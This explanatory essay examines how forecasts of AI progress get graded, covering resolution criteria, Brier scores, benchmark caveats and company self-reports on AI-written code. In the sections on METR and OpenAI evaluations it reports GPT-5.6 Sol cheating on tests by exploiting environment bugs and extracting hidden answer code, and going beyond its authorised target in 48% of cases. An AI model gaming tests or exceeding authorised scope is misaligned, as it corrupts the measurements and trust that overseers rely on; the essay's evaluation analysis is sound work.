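# What Evidence Should Count When Grading AI Forecasts: Public and Private Information

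## What does grading an AI forecast involve?

People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often state a probability that some event will happen by some date. Grading such a forecast means finding out afterwards whether the event happened and turning the answer into a score. Checking the outcome is easy for rainfall or an election, because an official body publishes the figure. It is harder for AI, because much of what forecasters predict takes place inside companies or on personal computers, where graders mostly can't look.

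A forecast can be hard to grade when the predicted event may have happened without being publicly documented. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher and one of the 421 forecasters covered in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, gave about an 80% chance that AIs would be able to organise a child's birthday party by the end of the year. She reviewed the prediction in August in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable's answer was that an AI had probably already organised such a party without anyone documenting it publicly. Sol's answer was that AIs probably couldn't do it yet. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer but graded the prediction as unclear.

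Neither model could name a specific party. The two verdicts give different weight to the absence of a published case.

### From a sentence to a score

A grader has to decide what the prediction means, choose the sources, determine the outcome and compute a score, preferably in that order. A grader who chooses the sources after seeing what they contain can choose ones that support a preferred outcome.

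Resolution criteria are rules, written in advance, that state what counts as the predicted event and which sources will be used to decide whether it happened. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares them to a legal contract between the people who forecast on a question. If two forecasters read the criteria carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, one will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own.

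Cotra's January post on Planned Obsolescence describes the party in fair detail. The AI has to find a time that suits the guests of honour, invite 20 or so guests, keep track of the replies, and order the right amount of food, along with a cake and decorations on the right theme, all within the budget and everyone's dietary restrictions. But the post doesn't settle whether such a party must actually have taken place. She listed it among tasks that AIs "probably will be able to do" by 31 December 2026. That is a claim about ability, and on that reading it could be true even if no parent had tried. Fable's answer was that it had probably happened, which is a claim about an actual party.

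In August Cotra wondered whether AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as email and a browser) could already do the whole job of planning a child's party if somebody put more effort into the set-up, and spent more on computing, than the party was worth to them. A footnote to the January post partly settles whether that would count, since it gives the AI a budget comparable to what a person would charge for the same work. An AI that costs as much as a human party planner would therefore count, even if few parents would pay that much. The footnote doesn't specify how much effort the set-up may take.

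Metaculus separates questions about what a given source publishes from questions that use the source to approximate the truth. A question about how many electoral votes a candidate will win according to the Electoral College is about the source. A question about Covid deaths according to the CDC, the American public health agency, is about the deaths themselves, and the agency's count is an acceptable approximation. This distinction matters if the source becomes unavailable, because a grader can use another source for the second kind of question.

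In one tracking forecast for 2026, Cotra predicted the longest "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, would have *reported* by the end of the year, so METR's publications determine the result. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate, here 50%. She named no source for her party prediction. Her only fallback, for tasks that would be hard to test directly because of the budgets involved, was "the best judgment of my friends who really understand current AI capabilities". Readers cannot question those friends, so her criteria allow private evidence.

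A grader who searches public sources finds examples that come close to the prediction but don't meet it. *I Built an AI Agent to Find My Toddler's Birthday Party Venue*, for instance, describes an agent Neelanjana Basu built for her toddler's fourth birthday. The agent researches venues against her criteria, logs them, drafts an email to each and flags the decisions she has to make. It is useful, but it covers only the venue, while Cotra's list also includes the replies, the food and the cake.

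### Deciding the outcome

Resolution is the decision, made after the event or the deadline, on how a forecast turned out. A prediction with a deadline can resolve yes as soon as the event happens, but it can resolve no only after the deadline has passed. Sol's "not yet" in August therefore did not make Cotra's forecast wrong, because its deadline was 31 December.

The grader may be the forecaster, a platform, a panel, an outside reviewer or an AI model, but in every case the job differs from forecasting. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), a thesis on using AI models as graders, describes forecasting as reasoning about an uncertain future, tested by whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It describes resolution as determining whether a past event occurred, given the evidence and the criteria, and places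 this closer to fact-checking.

Even fact-checking sometimes goes wrong. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions, mostly on politics, economics and the courts, and resolve them some months later. Three copies of an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, about 9%, and an agent running on a different model decided those. An expert forecaster then resolved 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this an error rate of about 5%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. In two of the four, the system had answered yes or no, but the expert would have annulled the question (closed it without scoring it) because the data needed to decide it were not available. Bosse and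 colleagues also noticed that the Gemini agents tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question's criteria allowed the source.

These questions were easy in the sense that they had already passed filters for clear wording and for whether an AI agent could resolve them. The birthday party question probably would not have passed.

The party forecast is hard to grade mainly because the grader has to interpret an absence of reports. Graders often take that absence to mean the event didn't happen. *2025 in AI predictions* grades a prediction of a serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of people dead, as "Likely false. No strong indication that this is true." That seems right, because newspapers would have reported a disaster of that size. Cotra uses the same reasoning for a harder task on her list, a wedding with 100 guests, because she would have heard about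 the first one that an AI planned from end to end. But a children's party planned by an AI might leave no public evidence, only emails in one parent's inbox.

Suppose, for illustration, that a grader starts at even odds that the event happened, and that nobody publishes reports of events that didn't happen. If the event would become public 95% of the time, finding no report lowers the grader's probability from 50% to about 5%. If it would become public only 10% of the time, finding no report lowers the probability only to 47%. The party looks much closer to the second case. Fable's verdict and Sol's could then both be reasonable given the lack of reports, and each would mostly reflect the view of AI that the grader started with.

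### The Brier score

Once there is an outcome, the arithmetic is short. The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score: take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over all the forecasts. For n forecasts with probabilities p and outcomes x,

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − x)²

Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Cotra's 80% on the party comes to

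(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens, and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

The verdict therefore changes her score on this prediction by 0.60, and the larger penalty is sixteen times the smaller. The formula also cannot score a verdict of "unclear", so her total depends on how the grader handles such cases.

The measure comes from weather forecasting. Meteorologists could compare their forecasts with the actual weather, but Brier (1950) wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that checking weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, and that one of the main difficulties was agreeing on a scale of goodness.

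What recommends the Brier score over simpler rules is that it is "proper", which means that forecasters get their best score on average by stating what they actually believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows how an innocent-looking rule fails this test. Suppose the score is just the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct answer, and the question is whether a fair die will come up six. The true chance is about 17%, but the forecaster does better on average by saying 5%, and better still by saying 0%. Under the Brier score, someone who believes p and states q can expect a penalty of

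p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term doesn't depend on what the forecaster says. The second is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. A person who believes 80% and says so can expect 0.16, while one who believes 80% and says 99% to look bold can expect about 0.20. (Metaculus itself builds its scores on the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. That rule is also proper, and much harsher on confident mistakes.)

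A single score is still not very informative. Cotra made five predictions at about 80% and expected to get four right, so a penalty of 0.64 for one miss would not be a sign of bad judgment. Metaculus also warns against reading much into scores on individual questions. Skill begins to stand out from luck only over many questions, and any habitual error in resolving those questions then has many chances to affect the total.

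### Who can see the evidence, who can check it, and who gains

Public evidence is anything a reader can look up, while private evidence is available only to some people, such as a company's internal measurements or a confidential conversation. People who prefer public evidence usually also want it to be checkable and to come from someone who doesn't profit from the verdict, but publication doesn't guarantee either.

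Some public statements can't be checked by outsiders. In October 2026, Marissa Mayer, the former chief executive of Yahoo, talked to The New York Times about Dazzle, an AI assistant that her startup is developing. According to *Fosta șefă Yahoo a întrebat inteligența artificială ce are special propria fiică*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, Mayer says that she uses Dazzle to plan her children's parties and that it proposed a glow-in-the-dark theme for her son's birthday. Readers can't find out how much of the planning the software did, and some of it may have been done by people, since IBTimes UK's *Former Yahoo CEO Marissa Mayer Used AI to Describe Her Daughter* reports her as saying that Dazzle brings in human assistance for complicated requests. Mayer also has a company to promote. The commentary on the interview doesn't help a grader either. Warner (2026), in *Should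 You Outsource Your Child's Birthday Party to AI?*, discusses whether parents should hand over the job, but a grader needs to know whether an AI has done it.

Evidence can also be private but verifiable, meaning that someone with no stake in the grade can check it. For example, a testing body with no stake in any AI company might write a set of problems, keep them secret so that developers cannot train their models on them (a held-out test set), run the models itself and publish only the scores. The problems and the models' answers would be private, but the body could show them in confidence to a second examiner.

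Graders, like sources, can have a stake in the result. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI, resolved the questions in a survey of predictions about 2025 and chose the scoring method. He explains in the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he therefore stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. Cotra was grading her own forecasts, and a yes on the party would have helped her score. She leaned towards no, which is some reason to trust her on this case, though the underlying facts are no easier to check.

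Apart from private evidence about the outcome, a forecaster may have had private knowledge when predicting, which affects how much skill a good score shows. Cotra registered a forecast for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, about a week before OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the top score from about 2% to about 24%. An OpenAI employee who answered the same question that week might have beaten her simply by having seen the result. But inside knowledge doesn't guarantee a better forecast. Metaculus cites work by the political scientist Philip Tetlock in which pooled predictions beat those of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

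### The kinds of source

Graders of AI forecasts draw on these kinds of source:

- benchmark scores, the results of AI models on fixed sets of test problems
- company statements, in which developers describe their own systems, staff or revenue
- press reports, including those that rest on unnamed sources
- retrospective reviews, published documents that go back over past predictions and give each a verdict
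- expert panels, whose members decide an outcome by their own judgment
- private testimony, which people with inside access give to a grader in confidence

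## How far can published benchmarks settle a forecast?

Benchmark scores seem to be the easiest evidence for a grader to use, because anyone can look them up. If a forecaster predicts a score of 60% by December, the grader apparently only has to subtract that from the actual score. The survey about 2025 that Cotra answered is a good test of this, because its organisers published the questions, the median forecasts and the outcomes.

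### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website of explainers and demonstrations about AI, ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) write in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they promoted it on Twitter, through a mailing list and in their own networks, and that 421 respondents remained after they filtered the data. All the questions were optional. According to Epoch AI, 73% of the respondents claimed professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their medians are therefore a poor guide to what experts in general expected, though this doesn't affect the outcomes against which the forecasts are graded.

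Five questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong human solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from public software projects, Cybench has 40 tasks from cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld has more than 360 everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath is the set of mathematics problems on which OpenAI's o3 made its sudden jump. Two other questions asked about revenue and public opinion.

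| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

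The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath look almost perfect. But the RE-Bench question asked for the best score on all seven tasks, and the organisers resolved it with the 1.13 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored on five of them. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if anyone had evaluated them. That makes 1.13 a lower bound on what the best model of 2025 could do on those five tasks, but not on all seven, because the two missing tasks could raise or lower the average. Gemini's seven-task average would have been 0.95 if it had scored 0.5 on both missing tasks, and 1.24 if it had scored 1.5 on both.

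The Cybench outcome has a similar gap, but it makes little difference. Cotra explains on Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic had rebuilt only 39 of the 40 tasks and that Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them. With the missing task, the score would have been either 80% or 82.5%, both well above the median forecast. The error in the starting value mattered more. The organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points, to 62%. The same rise from 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, with about half the error.

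Epoch AI first published an OSWorld score of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the median forecaster's error from about 6 points to about 13. The computer science students who supplied the human baseline had completed 72.4% of the tasks, so the correction also made a forecast that AI would match them by the end of 2025 correct, by 0.2 points. However, the models and the students didn't take quite the same test. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and kept editing afterwards, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live data from the web.

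### Revenue and risk levels in the same survey

The revenue question asked for annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI now estimates that the figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. Multiplying the later figure by 3.4 gives about $21.8 billion, so the outdated baseline explains roughly 40% of the forecast's shortfall, and the companies' unexpectedly fast growth explains the rest. Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the revenue intervals contained it, the lowest share for any question.

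Cotra forecast about $17 billion. She had misread the question as asking for total revenue over the year, which did come to about $17 billion. She concluded that the misreading probably hadn't affected her forecast, because she had just multiplied the baseline she was given. Because xAI bought the social network X during the year, the organisers had to estimate how much of the merged company's revenue came from AI.

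In four more questions, respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would report a higher risk level for its own models by the end of 2025 under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. The medians by category were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy (which covers evading shutdown and self-improvement), 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 40% for persuasion. OpenAI reported higher levels for cybersecurity and autonomy early in the year. In April it replaced the framework with a version that had no persuasion category and tracked biological and chemical risks differently.

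In May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that they would resolve both affected questions as ambiguous. They did so for persuasion but resolved the weapons question as yes. A forecaster who gave the median answers would have an average Brier score of 0.14 on cybersecurity and autonomy alone. Adding the weapons question, on which the median answer scores 0.49, raises the average to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything.

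### One model, two set-ups

A benchmark score depends on the test conditions, such as the number of attempts allowed, as well as on the model. Binksmith and colleagues refused to count o3's score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because it came from the best of five attempts at each problem, and a working engineer doesn't have the hidden tests needed to identify the best attempt. On RE-Bench, however, they accepted a starting score based on 128 attempts at each task by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI still lists 71.7% as the state of the art on SWE-bench Verified after the o3 announcement, so the survey's organisers and its analyst disagree about the score at the start of the year.

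Another condition is the harness, the software that passes problems to the model and returns its answers. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the model must discover by playing, shows how much the harness can matter. In September 2026, the organisation behind it published two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses developer-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work. The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% under the adapter with reasoning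 effort set to "none", but only 62.7% under the Standard harness at maximum effort.

Both figures are genuine, and ARC Prize ran both tests itself. But suppose a question had asked whether any model would pass 90% by that day, without naming a harness. A forecaster who gave this a 20% chance would receive a penalty of 0.64 if the grader accepted the adapter score and 0.04 if the grader accepted only the Standard one. The grader should choose the score that fits the forecast's purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, while the adapter score is better evidence of what Astra can do with the tools its developer supplies.

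Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage also compared them directly. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained that retaining the reasoning and condensing the conversation raised Sol's score. A grader who relied on the press comparison would therefore have credited Astra with some progress that came from the harness.

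### Faulty and leaked tests

SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from bugs that programmers have already fixed in public software. The model receives a description of the bug and the code as it was before the fix, and it passes if its fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, after the survey's organisers had resolved their question at 80.9%.

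OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests require details that the problem description never mentions. One imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function another name. Other tests check for extra features. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.

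OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns for each problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, it did so after recalling a parameter that was in the software's release notes but not in the problem description.

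These findings bear on Epoch AI's question in the survey of why the best score hadn't come closer to 90%. OpenAI's audit implies that 82 problems are faulty, about 16% of the whole set, counting only the hard problems it audited. If a model with no inside knowledge couldn't solve those 82, it could score at most about 84%, less than the median forecast of 88%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems were holding scores at 80%, because other analyses had put the error rate at between 5% and 10%, and because in its own runs at least one model had solved each of 87% of the problems. But 87% is about 435 problems, and only 418 lie outside the 82, so on these figures models must have solved at least 17 of the faulty ones. Leaked answers are a plausible explanation, and would make the 87% consistent with a limit of 84% for models without inside knowledge.

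OpenAI has a stake here because it helped build the benchmark and competes on it. Still, some of its evidence counts against its own model, and the problems are public, so others can check its examples.

The outcome of 80.9% can stand, because the question asked for the best score on this benchmark. The score is much weaker evidence of how good AI had become at programming. Lifland's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* marks the scenario *AI 2027* as too fast on the same benchmark, and that grade has the same limitation. Moving to a newer test may not help. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

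### How METR revises a time horizon

Some published scores are estimates from a statistical model, so they can change without anyone running a new test. One example is the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task an AI model can complete. It isn't the length of time an AI can work alone, as one of the method's main authors stresses in a January 2026 post (METR 2026). A model with a horizon of several hours may finish a task of that length much faster.

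In a post of 20 March on the assumptions behind its estimates, METR (2026) sets out the calculation. Each model attempts about 230 tasks, usually eight times each. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures. For a task that takes a person time t, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

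80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is only about 1 hour 10 minutes. Those values are close to METR's for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A forecast about "the time horizon" that doesn't state the success rate could therefore be off by a factor of ten.

Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure mistakenly included an extra term that penalised steep curves. This made every fitted curve slightly too shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.0, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Anyone who had predicted that Opus 4.6 would reach 14 hours went from right to wrong, although the model hadn't changed.

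A forecast like Cotra's, about what METR will have reported by a deadline, is most naturally graded against the figure that stood on that day. A forecast about ability is better graded against the corrected figure. But a difference of two hours is not strong evidence, because METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions. They are this wide mainly because the result depends so heavily on which tasks happen to be in the set.

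### A tested model without a usable score

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

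- about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, METR's usual rule, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours
- about 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

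Cotra's median for the longest horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she put only a 20% chance on less than 15. Judged by the Sol report alone, her median was far too high or far too low, depending on which row a grader picks. The sensible course is to treat Sol as having no measured horizon, but the "longest reported horizon" then leaves out a leading model. It leaves out others too, since Metavert lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no published horizon. The longest horizon METR reports can therefore be much shorter than that of the best existing model.

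### The developer's score and the independent run

A second tester can get a lower score than the developer announced. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath. Binksmith and colleagues marked that score as unconfirmed because they didn't know what the run had cost. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, also ran o3, and the model's highest score in those runs was about 18.7%.

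A year later, the best score on Epoch AI's own runs was more than twice that, but the discrepancy would have mattered to anyone grading forecasts at the time. If a forecaster had given a 70% chance that a model would score above 20% by the end of 2024, the penalty would be 0.09 using OpenAI's figure and 0.49 using Epoch AI's. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI exaggerated, because it tested a pre-release version of o3 and the conditions may also have differed. Epoch AI says that its own results are often somewhat lower than developers'.

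Survey respondents who answered after the announcement started from OpenAI's figure of 24%, but the organisers took the final score of 40.7% from Epoch AI. By Epoch AI's measurements, the best score rose 22 points, from 18.7% to 40.7%. A respondent who started at 24% and forecast 40% expected a rise of only 16 points. The median forecast was therefore nearly perfect partly because a starting score that was too high offset an expected rise that was too small.

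An outside tester isn't always fully independent. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change any conclusions. But it also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Other results come only from the developer. OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target, and reported on Astra's launch page that Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. No outsider has repeated that test, so a grader can use the numbers only as a self-report.

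### Held-out test sets

A high score on a held-out test set is better evidence of ability because the answers are less likely to have leaked. A held-out set also lets the tester check the public part of a benchmark. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five that it uses from RE-Bench. When METR recalculated models' time horizons on the private tasks alone, most changed by 5% to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop is consistent with leaked answers, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 is also strong on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR's analyst suspects that a handful of tasks has a large effect on the result. Whatever the cause, a reader with access only to the public tasks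 could not have made this comparison.

How much protection a held-out set gives depends on who has access to it. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and, according to Binksmith and colleagues, has the problems and solutions except for a holdout of 50 questions. Only those 50 are therefore held out for OpenAI's models, while the whole set is held out for a rival without that access. Running a test also exposes it to some extent, because the questions have to be sent to the developer's servers if the model runs there. Sol's behaviour showed that a model may also find hidden material during the test.

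Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Outsiders can check OpenAI's complaints about SWE-bench Verified against the published problems, but with a private set they have to rely on the tester. A small public sample of the same kind and difficulty would help.

### What to record beside a score

A grader who uses a benchmark score should record the exact model, the date, the set-up, the tester and the version of the test. They should note both when the result was published and when they read it, and save a copy of the page, because pages change, as Epoch AI's OSWorld figure did. The set-up includes the harness, the number of attempts, the reasoning effort and the treatment of cheating. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes its two harnesses, which makes the harness easier to record. When naming the tester, the grader should also note any right the developer had to block publication.

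The version of a test matters even when its name stays the same. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced its current set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. The change raised the number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and horizons from before and after it come from different tests.

| Score | Model | Date | Set-up | Tester | Version |
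|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 24% | o3, before release | Announced December 2024 | Cost of the run unknown | OpenAI | Original three tiers |
| Cybench, 82% | Claude Opus 4.5 | By the end of 2025 | Number of attempts to be checked | Anthropic | 39 of the 40 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard harness, maximum reasoning effort | ARC Prize | Semi-Private set |
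| 50% time horizon, 12.0 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | Corrected March 2026 | Public and private tasks together | METR | Time Horizon 1.1 |

A grader can still grade a forecast when an entry is missing, as long as no plausible entry would change the verdict. One missing Cybench task could not have made the median forecast of 62% accurate. But the verdict on a forecast that AI would match the students on OSWorld depends on a fifth of a percentage point, so a grader who doesn't know which version of the tasks each side attempted should leave it open.

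## When is a company's statement about itself good enough?

No public benchmark measures how much of a company's code AI writes, or how much faster its researchers work with AI than without it. The company has those data, but it also wants to sell products and impress investors. Forecasts about such things therefore tend to depend on self-reports, which are statements by a company or its staff about their own performance, unchecked by anyone else.

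### AI writing 90% of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told an interviewer he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". Because of the word "may", hardly any outcome could prove the twelve-month prediction wrong. The three-to-six-month prediction has a number and a deadline, September 2025, but Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant.

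Amodei discussed the prediction again that September, when he said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with, "that is absolutely true". Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei said this was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Several news articles reported his first statement to Benioff without this qualification.

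The two answers are far apart. Suppose AI writes 90% of the code on teams that produce 40% of Anthropic's code, and 25% of the code on its other teams. The company-wide average is then 51%.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reached about the same average when he graded the prediction in October. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he estimates that AI wrote around 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged, meaning lines added to a code base other employees use. A minority of teams were near 90%. If the count includes any code that was at all useful, such as single-use scripts, he thinks the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. He concluded that the prediction had not come true.

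Readers can check only part of this grade. Greenblatt quotes the public interviews, but his sources also include private discussions with Anthropic employees, and he shows no calculation behind his 50% estimate. He also had a small stake, because he had predicted that Amodei would be wrong. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published later, allows a rough check. It puts Claude's share of merged code in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80% in May 2026. A straight line from 3% to 80% passes through 44% in October 2025, which fits Greenblatt's estimate, though nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the rise was steady.

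### Three readings, three grades

If Amodei meant all the code in the world, he was wrong by such a wide margin that a grader doesn't need good sources to show it. In September 2025 The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI generated about 40% of all code and only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but other figures are no closer to 90%. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at about 30% in April 2025, and that a study in *Science* found about 29% for Python functions by American programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub.

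The grade for merged code at Anthropic is probably "false". Greenblatt's figure of 50% and Amodei's qualifier "not uniformly" both support this, and Amodei's qualifier is the best public evidence because it weakened his own claim. The grade for all useful code there should stay open, because no one has published a measurement for September 2025 and the answer depends on which scripts count as useful.

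Greenblatt calls it charitable to read Amodei's prediction as about Anthropic. A different reading may be more charitable, since AI might write a larger share of the code at companies that mostly produce routine websites. But Anthropic is the company Amodei later cited in his own defence.

Amodei gave no probability, but Greenblatt suggests treating the forecast as about 65% for the six-month deadline, which lets a grader compute a Brier penalty for each reading.

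| Whose code | Evidence for about September 2025 | Grade | Penalty at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code | Estimates between 20% and 40% | False | 0.42 |
| Merged code at Anthropic | Greenblatt's 50%, Amodei's "not uniformly" | Probably false | 0.42 |
| All useful code at Anthropic | Greenblatt's guess of closer to 90% than 50% | Open | 0.12 if true, 0.42 if false |

### What Anthropic counted later

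Later figures can't change whether Amodei met a deadline in September 2025, but they show how much the percentage depends on which code is counted. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, wrote that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%.

The figure for May 2026, over 80%, is more precise. It covers lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. According to a footnote, the company's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimate included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic says the 80% is conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and because some of the lines not attributed to Claude were generated automatically by ordinary software, so no human wrote those either.

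Whether Claude had reached 90% could depend on whether automatically generated lines count. If Claude wrote 80 of every 100 merged lines, ordinary software generated 12, and people wrote 8, Claude's share would be 80% of all merged lines, but 91% (80 of 88) with the generated lines excluded. Greenblatt had expected the prediction to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, so by June 2026 at the latest, and whether he was right also depends on whether those lines count.

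News coverage tends to omit such details. The Decoder's headline on the article put Claude's share at over 90%. Anthropic's newest description, in its August 2026 Risk Report, is vaguer than the May figure. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the report puts Claude's share of merged production code at a "large majority".

### OpenAI's automated research intern

Unlike Amodei, who judged his own prediction in a few spoken remarks, OpenAI judged its own in a written announcement with data. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal in October 2025 of having an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that "according to our measurements" the company had met that goal.

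OpenAI defines a research intern as AI that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of them long enough to keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. It gives this definition in the same paragraph where it claims success. Unless OpenAI had published this wording earlier, forecasters who bet on the goal in 2025 had to guess what would count as an intern.

Much of the published data describes how heavily OpenAI's researchers use AI agents:

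- By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.
- The agents together worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.
- The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the available computing power had grown too.

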